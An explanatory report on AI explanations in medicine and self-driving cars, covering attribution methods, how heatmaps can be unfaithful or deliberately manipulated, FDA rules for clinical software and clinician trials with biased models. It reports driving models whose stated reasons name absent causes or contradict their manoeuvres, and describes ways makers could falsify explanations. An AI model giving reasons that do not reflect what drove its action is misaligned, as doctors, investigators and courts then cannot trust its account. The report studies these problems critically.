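# Explanations of AI decisions in medicine and self-driving cars, and who answers when they are manipulated

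## Who relies on explanations of AI decisions, and how an explanation can mislead

Hospitals and carmakers use AI systems whose workings no person can follow step by step. An image classifier or a driving system contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and reading them does not tell a doctor why the system labelled a scan abnormal. The companies that develop and sell these systems ("makers") therefore often add an explanation, meaning any output that someone offers as the reason for a decision, such as a coloured overlay on an image, a list of weighted factors or a sentence. Doctors, regulators, crash investigators and courts use explanations to check a system and to work out who was at fault when it does harm. But an explanation can be wrong, and people can alter it without changing the decision.

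*PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier, shows the kind of explanation usually used in hospitals. The classifier sorts X-rays into nine categories, including normal lungs, obstructive lung disease and changes to the chest wall. Its developers lay a heatmap over the X-ray, with red marking the areas that most influenced the prediction. A radiologist has some reason to take the result seriously if the red covers a shadow in the lung, and reason to doubt it if the red covers a metal clip or the letter that marks the patient's left side.

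Explanations of a self-driving car's decisions are often single sentences. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model, which here means a system that takes in camera images and produces text and a planned path. The model writes its reason before planning about six seconds of driving. According to eWeek's *Nvidia Built a Self-Driving Car That Can Explain Why It's Braking*, the first car due to carry Alpamayo was the Mercedes-Benz CLA, with a conventional driving system running alongside as a backup. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical sentence: "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". Anyone who accepts this as an explanation accepts both that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian was a cause of the slowing.

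The X-ray heatmap, which radiologists also call a saliency map, is an attribution. An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature or pixel a number for its influence on the decision. The heatmap is also post-hoc, because a separate method computes it after the classifier has produced its result. The driving sentence is neither an attribution nor post-hoc. Heatmaps are the most common form of explanation in medicine. *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* cites a survey in which 37% of diagnostic test studies in radiology included some kind of explanation, most often a visual one.

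An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the decision, and plausible if it looks right to a person. The *PulmoX-Net* study illustrates how easily a reader can mistake evidence of plausibility for evidence of faithfulness. Clinicians reviewed 100 of its heatmaps and found that 95% at least partly matched the expected site of the abnormality, while 9% put visible weight on image artefacts. The average plausibility score was 4.39 out of 5. These are good results for plausibility, but they don't establish faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, that a map can agree perfectly with a human annotation while the model relies on something outside the annotated area. The classifier had also got all 100 images right, so the review doesn't show how the heatmaps look when the classifier is wrong,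 which is when a doctor most needs them. People already tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, which researchers call automation bias, and an explanation that is plausible but not faithful gives them another reason to do so.

### Who reads an explanation, and for what

Clinicians use heatmaps to judge whether an AI's output is based on the right part of an image. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study that used arm and shoulder X-rays from an Australian hospital, included heatmaps so that participants could see whether the AI's abnormality score came from the appropriate area or from one they thought irrelevant.

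Patients seldom see the heatmap, but they may want to know how a diagnosis was reached before they agree to treatment. Writers on medical ethics disagree about whether patients or their doctors need an explanation of the AI's output for this purpose. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Opponents of a requirement note that doctors prescribe drugs such as metformin without fully knowing how they work, because trials show that the drugs are effective. Supporters reply that trial results for a drug carry over to a new hospital more reliably than results for a model. They cite a model for diabetic eye disease that beat specialists during development but could not grade many images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand.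 Blackman and Veerapen lean towards the opponents. They argue that a clinician can compare the patient with the people in the training data without an explanation of the individual output. The clinician can make that comparison only if the maker discloses who was in the training data.

In a car, the passenger uses an explanation to decide how far to trust the vehicle, and the driver of a partly automated car may need one to take over in time. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, report that most people want an explanation after a near-crash but care less about one during ordinary driving. They want it in plain language, while engineers want detail so they can change the model. In a post about its newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA recommends reading the planned path and the stated reason together to tell whether a failure began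 in perception, reasoning or path generation.

The remaining readers see the explanation after the event. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) list regulators, who set the rules, and auditors, who check that a system complies with them, as well as insurers and accident investigators. They illustrate the investigator's position with the "Molly problem", a thought experiment from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when an empty self-driving car hits her, and there are no witnesses. The investigator has to learn from the car what it observed and which road rules and signs it acted on. A court may later use the same material to decide whether somebody failed in a duty. The explanation can be evidence both of what the system did and of what a doctor or driver who saw the explanation ought to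 have noticed.

Clinicians and passengers can act on an explanation in time to prevent harm, but investigators and courts examine the decision afterwards and depend on the information someone chose to store.

### How attribution methods get their numbers

Sarpong and Commey set out the arithmetic behind the best-known methods.

A gradient heatmap colours each pixel by how fast the model's score for a diagnosis, f, would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This rate, the derivative, can mislead where the score has levelled off. If f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), where x is the pixel's brightness, raising x from 0 to 1 lifts the score by 0.993, but the derivative at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the map would show a decisive pixel as almost irrelevant.

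Grad-CAM, the method behind the *PulmoX-Net* heatmaps, uses the network's last layer of image filters. This layer produces a set of coarse grids, each recording where one pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. Enlarging the result to the size of the X-ray gives a smooth blob, which the *PulmoX-Net* paper warns readers to treat as a rough location, not the outline of a lesion.

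LIME works without access to the model's internals. It makes many copies of the input with parts masked out and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and uses the weights in that sum as the attribution.

SHAP scores each feature using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If features are revealed one at a time, with reference values standing in for those still hidden, the score for feature i is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all possible orders. Here S is the set of features revealed before i, and v is the model's output when only the features in a given set are known. With d features there are 2^d such sets, so beyond about 20 features software generally has to estimate the average from a sample or exploit the model's structure.

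These methods measure different things, and their results also depend on settings that the reader of a heatmap rarely sees. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1, and outputs 1. Each feature gets half the credit if the reference point sets both to 0, but the second gets all of it if the reference point already sets the first to 1. Neither result is an error. The differences are large on real models. In one comparison cited in the survey, across six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

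### Three ways an explanation can mislead

An explanation is manipulated when someone deliberately makes it misleading while leaving the decision the same or nearly the same. Sarpong and Commey's survey covers experiments in which tiny changes to an image produce a different heatmap, and others in which a model discriminates while LIME and SHAP show innocent reasons for its decisions.

An unfaithful explanation does not reflect what produced the decision, and this is often unintentional. For example, when researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, heatmaps made with an older method called guided backpropagation looked much the same as before, so they can have shown little of what the network had learned. Written explanations can also be unfaithful. *Alpamayo-R1* warns that a driving model which has only learned to imitate examples may name causes absent from the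 scene or give a reason that contradicts its own manoeuvre. NVIDIA added a further training stage to reduce both faults. But Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found with a later model in the series that the stated need to stop could change far more than the planned path did.

Sometimes an outsider cannot check an explanation because the necessary sensor data, logs or stored outputs are missing, or because their owner withholds them. In the Molly case, the investigator would consult the driving data recorder, which stores safety-relevant events of automated driving. If it stored too little, or the maker withholds the data, the investigator cannot test the maker's account of the crash, even if that account is true.

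Who is to blame depends on which of these has happened, and the explanation alone will seldom show which. A heatmap that someone has tampered with can look identical to one that a poor method produced. Telling them apart requires a record of the original image, the version of the model that was running and the settings of the explanation method.

Someone who wants to manipulate an explanation can intervene at four points:

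- The input. Anybody who handles the image file between the scanner and the classifier can alter pixels.
- The model. The maker controls training, and can train for acceptable-looking reasons as well as for correct decisions.
- The choice of method. Whoever configures the system picks the attribution method and its reference point. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching the reference from a blank image to an average one reversed the sign of most features' numbers.
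- The display. Between the numbers and the picture, software may smooth, clip, rescale or recolour the values, or hide everything below a threshold. Chest X-ray tools commonly show either a colour heatmap or a closed outline around the finding, as *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* describes, along with a confidence score. An outline leaves out the fainter areas that a heatmap could have shown.

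Intent is probably hardest to prove at two points, the choice of attribution method and the choice of threshold. Both choices are ordinary design work, and a maker who tried several options and kept the most reassuring one could describe that choice in innocent terms. Changing pixels to redraw a heatmap, by contrast, is hard to do by accident. With a driving model that writes its own reasons, the maker has no separate attribution method to choose, but the other three points remain.

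### Liability and two kinds of gap

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. A liability gap occurs when a victim has been wronged but cannot establish that anyone is liable. A responsibility gap occurs when harm was done and nobody can fairly be blamed for it. Omeiza and colleagues see a risk of responsibility gaps in automated driving because perception, planning and control each depend on contributions from several parties.

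A responsibility gap and a liability gap can occur separately. Suppose a manufacturer's technician secretly alters a classifier so that its heatmaps hide a known fault. A doctor relies on one of these heatmaps, and a patient's cancer goes untreated. By the time the patient sues, the logs are gone and nobody can show who changed what. This is a liability gap but not a responsibility gap, because the technician is plainly to blame. Now suppose that nobody could have foreseen the fault, and that the law makes the manufacturer pay whether or not it was careless. There is then a responsibility gap, because nobody is to blame, but the manufacturer is still liable.

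## The American rule that exempts medical software whose reasons a doctor can review

In the United States, an explanation can matter before any harm raises the question of liability, because it can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority to regulate a piece of software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the federal law on food, drugs and devices. This section excludes some software for health care professionals from the legal definition of a device. One condition is that the professionals can review the basis of the software's recommendations for themselves.

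The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated 29 January, sets out the agency's current reading of the section. It replaced a version dated 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may satisfy the statute in another way, but it shows which products the FDA intends to oversee.

The exemption is valuable to software makers because it frees them from the duties of device makers, who must register with the FDA, run a quality system, report adverse events and, for most AI devices, get clearance before sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450. Most reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

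### Two products and four criteria

Software is exempt only if it meets all four of the statute's criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as treatment guidelines.
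3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

One of the FDA's examples is a tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs. It takes the patient's diagnosis and demographic details from the medical record, searches a database of clinical studies and lists approved drugs in order of priority. It passes the first criterion because it reads no image or signal, the second because a recorded diagnosis is ordinary medical information, and the third because a ranked list leaves the choice to the doctor. To pass the fourth, the maker explains how it selected the studies, supplies the full reports with a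 note on the strength of each, identifies the studies closest to this patient and states the basis of the ranking. The doctor also sees the warnings from the drugs' labels.

Software that highlights abnormalities on an X-ray and rates their severity is not exempt. It fails the first criterion because it analyses an image. The FDA holds that it also fails the second and third, because an image is not "medical information" in the statute's sense and a severity rating is a specific diagnostic output. A classifier like *PulmoX-Net* would therefore remain a device even if its heatmaps were perfectly faithful, and so would software that only sharpened the X-ray or measured a nodule.

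Exempt software may, however, use a radiologist's written report on an image, or even a summary of what an authorised image-reading system found, such as the number of spots it marked. A doctor who reviews the basis of a recommendation may therefore learn that the image-reading system marked twelve spots without learning why it marked them.

### What the doctor should be able to review

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

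- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they must have;
- a plain-language account of how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data and the results of validation studies;
- relevant information about the individual patient, including anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value.

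The description of the general approach can include the algorithm's logic. The description of the data should let doctors judge whether the patients in it resemble their own, and the validation results should show any groups in which the algorithm is untested or performs inconsistently. A maker can write these first three items once, in a manual. The fourth has to be produced anew for each patient, and the FDA adds that doctors will find a recommendation easier to understand if they can see how the software applied its logic to that patient.

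The agency's examples of tools that do not qualify for the exemption show how much detail it expects. A tool that ranks treatments for depression works almost exactly like the chemotherapy tool, but it is a device because its maker does not supply the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. Another tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram based on the written report and the patient's record. Its maker discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. This tool is also a device, because doctors still cannot tell which items in the record it considers, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or how far the results apply to patients of different ethnicity or breast density.

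The FDA's guidance does not ask for an attribution or mention heatmaps. It comes closest when it also objects that the doctor using the mammogram tool has no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A list of SHAP scores could supply this, but so could a sentence matching the patient to a treatment guideline. The FDA also does not ask the maker to show that the variables on the screen are the ones the model used. It suggests that some developers may need usability tests, which could establish that doctors can follow an account but not that the account accurately describes how the model worked. The guidance mentions AI only briefly, as one kind of method that a maker might describe, and Covington, a law firm, complains that developers still do not know how an AI product can meet the criteria.

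The FDA considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet the fourth criterion, however well its maker documents it, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its output. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. The FDA does not plan to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. It would enforce them if the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

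The FDA bases its limit on urgent tools partly on automation bias. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which a doctor follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a doctor fails to act because the software gave no prompt. It argues that the bias grows when a decision is urgent because the doctor has less time to consider other information. In 2022 the agency put the limit under the third criterion, and critics objected that the statute contains no such condition. The version of 6 January moved the limit to the fourth criterion but left a stray reference behind, as the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) pointed out. The correction of 29 January deleted it.

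### How a misleading account can keep software out of review

The exemption depends on whether a doctor can review the basis for the software's recommendation, so a misleading account of that basis can let a product avoid FDA review. Suppose a company trains a model on hospital records to rank antidepressants, and the model learns mainly to favour whatever the hospital used to prescribe. A separate routine searches for published trials that support the top-ranked drug and displays them beside the patient's age and diagnosis. The trials are real and the patient's details are correct, but the display falsely implies that the trials produced the ranking. The product appears very similar to the FDA's chemotherapy example, so the company sells it as exempt, and no FDA reviewer examines the training data.

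The company's software would probably not legally qualify for the exemption. A maker who knows that the displayed basis is not the real one can hardly intend doctors to review the real one, so the company would be selling a device without clearance. But the developer first decides whether its software is a device, and the FDA may never have reason to check. The statute also lets the health secretary bring exempt software back under regulation, after notice and public comment, on finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Someone would first have to connect the harm to the software, without the adverse event reports that device makers must file.

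A maker could also give doctors an unfaithful list of factors after using LIME or SHAP in good faith. This case is legally harder because the fourth criterion depends on what the maker intends. A maker who meant to show doctors the basis for its software's recommendations, but failed, may arguably still satisfy the wording.

If the doctor reads the trials for the drug at the top of the list and finds that they support it, the patient gets a well-supported treatment, however the software arrived at it. This check protects the patient much less when the software has ranked a better drug ninth or left it out, because nothing on the screen gives the doctor a reason to look for that drug. Missing it would be an error of omission in the FDA's terms.

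The risk comes from software that works from medical records. Software that reads X-rays remains a medical device whatever its heatmap looks like, so the exemption does not apply to it.

### Arguments over the exemption

Supporters of the exemption point out that a licensed professional makes the decision and can reject the advice. They add that device regulation is slow and expensive. Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said in January that the agency would get out of the way of decision tools that doctors find useful. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner, had warned that under the 2022 guidance developers might limit what their products could do to avoid device rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes a similar argument about generative AI devices, though the Chamber accepts that rules can be too strict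 or too lenient.

Critics had some good grounds for objecting to the 2022 guidance. It required software to offer a list of options even where only one was clinically appropriate, which Covington describes as hard to reconcile with good practice. The FDA still classes software that gives a single recommendation as a device, but since January it has not intended to enforce the device rules if that recommendation is the only appropriate one and the software meets the other criteria.

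The exemption also rewards disclosure. The maker of the depression tool could escape regulation by providing the study reports and identifying the best matches, which would be useful to doctors in any case. Much of what the FDA wants under the fourth criterion is information about training data, which Blackman and Veerapen think a clinician needs more than an explanation of the individual output.

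One objection to the exemption is that it protects patients only if doctors do review the basis for a recommendation and can spot a bad one. This is doubtful enough that researchers have tested it in a trial. The loosening of January 2026 depends even more on doctors' judgment, because a single recommendation gives them no alternatives to prompt a second thought. The FDA has not defined when only one option is "clinically appropriate", so in practice the software's maker will often decide.

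*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, criticizes the FDA's limit on urgent tools. It points out that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article, published by an aeronautics institute, although physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. But if the bias is real, it presumably persists when a doctor has time to think, and the FDA claims only that urgency makes it worse. The agency treats time as enough to make independent review possible, and the guidance offers no evidence that doctors use the time that way.

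Even Gottlieb wants some medical AI regulated. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he has proposed that Congress write separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, so that these would be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

### What the FDA expects of devices it reviews

The FDA treats an explanation as desirable but optional for the devices it reviews. In June 2024, it issued a set of principles with the Canadian and British regulators, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles define a device's logic as information about how it reached an output, and explainability as the degree to which a person can understand that logic. They recommend giving users the logic "when this information is available and easily understood". A maker whose model yields no usable explanation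 can still follow the principles by disclosing information such as the model's performance, known biases and gaps in training data.

So the FDA expects more explanation from software it exempts than from devices it reviews. The agency has a reasonable motive, since the doctor is the main check on exempt software, while the maker of a reviewed device has to give the agency evidence about safety and performance.

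The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft on what makers should submit for review, addresses heatmaps more directly. It recommends that makers describe any display users can switch on or off, such as a heatmap, and how it might affect users' decisions. It also recommends that the labelling explain any visualisation that adds context to the output, and that the risk assessment cover the danger that users misunderstand a device because its logic is hard to follow. None of these recommendations calls for testing whether a heatmap accurately reflects how the device reached its output.

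The draft also addresses a fault that a faithful heatmap might expose. If all the melanoma photographs in a training set include a ruler, the model may learn to recognise rulers, and it will still seem accurate if the test photographs have the same flaw. The FDA therefore wants test data that developers have not seen, generally from clinical sites other than those that supplied the training data. A maker cannot defeat this check by manipulating a heatmap, because the check does not use one. The check can still miss the fault if doctors at the new sites also photograph melanomas with a ruler.

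The draft dates from January 2025, and the FDA had still not finalized it in October 2026. The agency had put finishing it on a second-tier list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finishing the draft is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

The FDA may regulate generative AI differently. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026, and in August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate such devices. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes one idea under discussion, which is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This monitoring could detect a fall in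 accuracy, but it would detect misleading explanations only if somebody stored the explanations with the results and checked them.

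## The trial that tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model

The FDA's exemption for medical software relies on doctors to review the basis for a recommendation and reject a bad one. In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians can do something similar with heatmaps. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose hospital patients with help from an AI model, showed heatmaps to about half of them, and deliberately made the model wrong in some cases.

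Physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took an online survey between April 2022 and January 2023. It covered nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood. Each case gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians then assessed three possible causes separately: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, a patient could have one of these diseases, several or none.

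Clinicians did the first two vignettes without AI, which gave a baseline. In the next six, the AI scored each disease from 0 to 100 for how likely it was. In the ninth, a hypothetical colleague gave advice that was always correct. trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the six AI vignettes in more detail. Three used a standard model, which was reasonably accurate. The other three used a model with one of these biases:

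- It always gave pneumonia a high score if the patient was 80 or older.
- It always gave heart failure a high score if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
- It always gave COPD a high score if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

Each clinician encountered only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model. Clinicians in the heatmap group saw a Grad-CAM heatmap over the X-ray whenever a disease scored above 50. Nobody told the participants which type of model they were using.

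| What the clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model, a change that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out that heatmaps help somewhat. But clinicians were still clearly less accurate with a biased model and a heatmap than with no AI. The extra 1.5 points from adding heatmaps to the standard model are also uncertain, because the two intervals overlap heavily.

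Accuracy on the affected disease probably fell by much more than 11.3 points, because the registry entry defines accuracy as the share of correct assessments across all three diseases, and the bias affected only one of them. The Hospitalist reports that the fall was mainly in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have. This fits the design, since all three biases pushed scores up. The trial provides less evidence about models that miss a disease, because a low score came with no heatmap.

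### What the biased models' heatmaps displayed

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a news release from the researchers' own university, the University of Michigan, reproduces a heatmap from the model with the age bias. The colour lies over the collar bones, ribs and spine, and outside the lungs. The researchers had trained this model to predict age and then presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia, so it picked up signs of age such as low bone density. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the fault to be obvious and had expected participants to notice it and stop relying on the model.

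The heatmap was roughly faithful to the model, and it looked implausible, as a faithful heatmap of a bad model ought to. That should have helped clinicians notice the fault, but it made little measurable difference.

Somebody who wanted these clinicians to accept a false pneumonia score would have gained little by moving the heatmap's colour from the bones to the lungs, since the unaltered heatmap had not stopped them from accepting it. Tampering is more useful against readers who treat bright collar bones as a warning, such as engineers or auditors. Protecting heatmaps from tampering will also do little for patients if doctors don't act on what the heatmaps show. The trial did not include a falsified heatmap, though, so we can't tell from it whether one centred on the lungs would have misled even more clinicians.

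Clinicians may have missed the fault partly because they did not know such a fault was possible. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of them were unaware that AI could be systematically biased. A clinician who has never heard of a model learning age in place of pneumonia may take the highlighted bones for a quirk of the display, or for something the AI can detect and people can't. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Training might help, but the trial did not test it.

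The result might be different in hospitals. The participants were answering a web survey, not treating patients. They were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and were not radiologists, who might have read the heatmaps better. They also saw only three vignettes with a biased model, while a doctor who used the same model for months might notice that it finds pneumonia in every patient over 80. But clinicians at work are often in a hurry, and Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues, in an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, expected time pressure to make errors from automation bias worse.

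### Heatmaps raise trust more reliably than accuracy

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The largest had 118 participants, fewer than the *JAMA* trial, so the review does not include that trial and is mostly separate evidence. Much of this evidence is weak, because the median study had 10 clinicians and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

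Among these studies, explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 that measured it, and clinicians considered them useful in 20 of the 22 that measured clinical usefulness. Only six directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong output, as the *JAMA* trial did. Explanations helped in two of the six, made things worse in two, and had no effect or a mixed one in the other two.

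Of 34 studies, 23 reported improved diagnostic performance. This number overstates the benefit of explanations, because it includes at least one study in which the improvement came almost entirely from the AI's answer. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first unaided (82.5% accuracy), then with the AI's diagnosis (87.7%), then with the diagnosis and a heatmap (88.5%). The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. It amounts to about seven of the 875 readings, and some of it could come from looking at the scan again, since the heatmap always came last. Of the changes the heatmaps prompted, 31% were wrong.

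Other studies in the review point the same way:

- Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate when researchers added heatmaps to the AI's predictions.
- Among 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy and had no effect on trust.
- Ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time even when researchers had deliberately chosen cases it got wrong. The format of the explanation, which in some cases was SHAP, made no difference.

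The reviewers also cite an experiment with 92 radiologists that fell outside their criteria because researchers had designed the explanations by hand. Over 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical attributes. This suggests that the problem in the *JAMA* trial is not confined to clinicians who seldom interpret X-rays.

Results from real clinical work are scarcer and less consistent. When 45 emergency physicians used an accurate model with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine reading of COVID-19 chest X-rays, they did not change their diagnoses. The model therefore didn't help them, though doctors who ignore an AI also can't be misled by it. A three-centre study that also used Grad-CAM reported a significant improvement in diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues attribute the difference to clinical setting, specialty and the design of the explanation.

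Clinicians' own reports are a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them. Twenty-seven ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood the AI's output. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to the explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A high trust score may therefore mean only that the display looks professional, and higher trust is bad for patients when the model is wrong.

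### Explanations that give doctors something to compare

The evidence is more encouraging for some other kinds of explanation. Example-based explanations show the doctor similar past cases, or an altered version of the image that would have changed the model's answer (a counterfactual). Ud Din and colleagues report that similar cases raised the accuracy of 16 readers from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another study, 10 clinicians who saw arguments for and against a diagnosis became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. Only these two studies found a clear safety benefit. The reviewers think such explanations work because they make doctors weigh alternatives, whereas a doctor can just glance at a heatmap.

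Both studies were small, however. In the largest study of example-based explanations, the 118 participants understood counterfactuals better than LIME and another attribution method, trusted them more and were more satisfied with them. But the participants were not experts, and the study measured how they felt about the explanations, not whether they got diagnoses right.

Concept-based explanations describe the model's reasoning in terms that doctors already use, such as whether an ultrasound image contains the right anatomical landmarks. In a study of 46 clinicians at six hospitals, these explanations were useful to clinicians in about three-quarters of cases. Studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison with attribution heatmaps. Ten radiologists rated the heatmaps poorly and complained that they highlighted the wrong places, while seven radiologists who used interactive concept-based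 explanations scored lesions more accurately. Doctors can also check a stated concept against the image. But in a study of six clinicians, concept scores and prototype images raised confidence in the model's predictions both when they were correct and when they were wrong.

Large language models can write out their reasoning, which gives doctors more to check than a patch of colour. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist typed in diagnoses for 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that was already old when the paper appeared: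 a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account leading to one diagnosis.

The step-by-step group was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the radiologists without AI, 7.2 points higher than those given only the diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those given the list. This improvement in specialists' measured accuracy is the strongest result in favour of explanations in any of these experiments.

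But the step-by-step group also got better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, and 65% for the first item on its list. The step-by-step group remained ahead in a regression that controlled for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when the researchers looked only at cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. They fairly point out that this second comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference, but that also leaves the size of the benefit from the explanation itself unclear.

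Spitzer and colleagues also measured how often radiologists followed wrong advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the top item on the list 80.0% of the time, the step-by-step answer 30.4% of the time, and the bare diagnosis 30.6% of the time. The researchers take the gap between the list and the step-by-step answer as a sign that visible reasoning helps doctors catch errors. This interpretation is hard to accept, because radiologists followed the wrong step-by-step answers about as often as the wrong bare diagnoses, which gave almost no reasoning. The list seems to have made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

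When the step-by-step diagnosis was correct, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was also correct and 94.0% of the time if the explanation was wrong. No harm followed, since these patients got the right diagnosis, but nothing in the radiologists' behaviour suggested that they had noticed the faulty reasoning. This matters because a model that reaches a correct diagnosis for bad reasons may get the next one wrong.

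Changing the layout of an explanation may affect trust without affecting accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 22 general practitioners an AI's reasoning about lung disease as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors trusted highlighted text most and took longest with flowcharts, but were about equally accurate with all four. They chose from only three possible answers and were right more than 95% of the time on average, so there was little room for a better layout to improve accuracy.

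### Explanations that researchers falsified on purpose

The explanations in the studies above were meant to be accurate, although some of the models were deliberately faulty. Two experiments from 2026 gave people explanations that the researchers knew to be false.

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) worked with eight clinicians in China, four with one to three years of experience and four with somewhat more. An AI recommended insulin doses for hospital patients and listed the factors behind each recommendation, with a number for each factor's influence. Over 40 cases with genuine explanations, the clinicians' average distance from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units without AI to 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from adding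 the explanation was not statistically significant. Their average confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49.

For 10 more cases, the researchers kept the AI's dose but shuffled the explanation, so that it showed factors with the influences of other factors. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make medical sense. The clinicians did not know about the change. The benefit of the explanation shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians were the worst affected.

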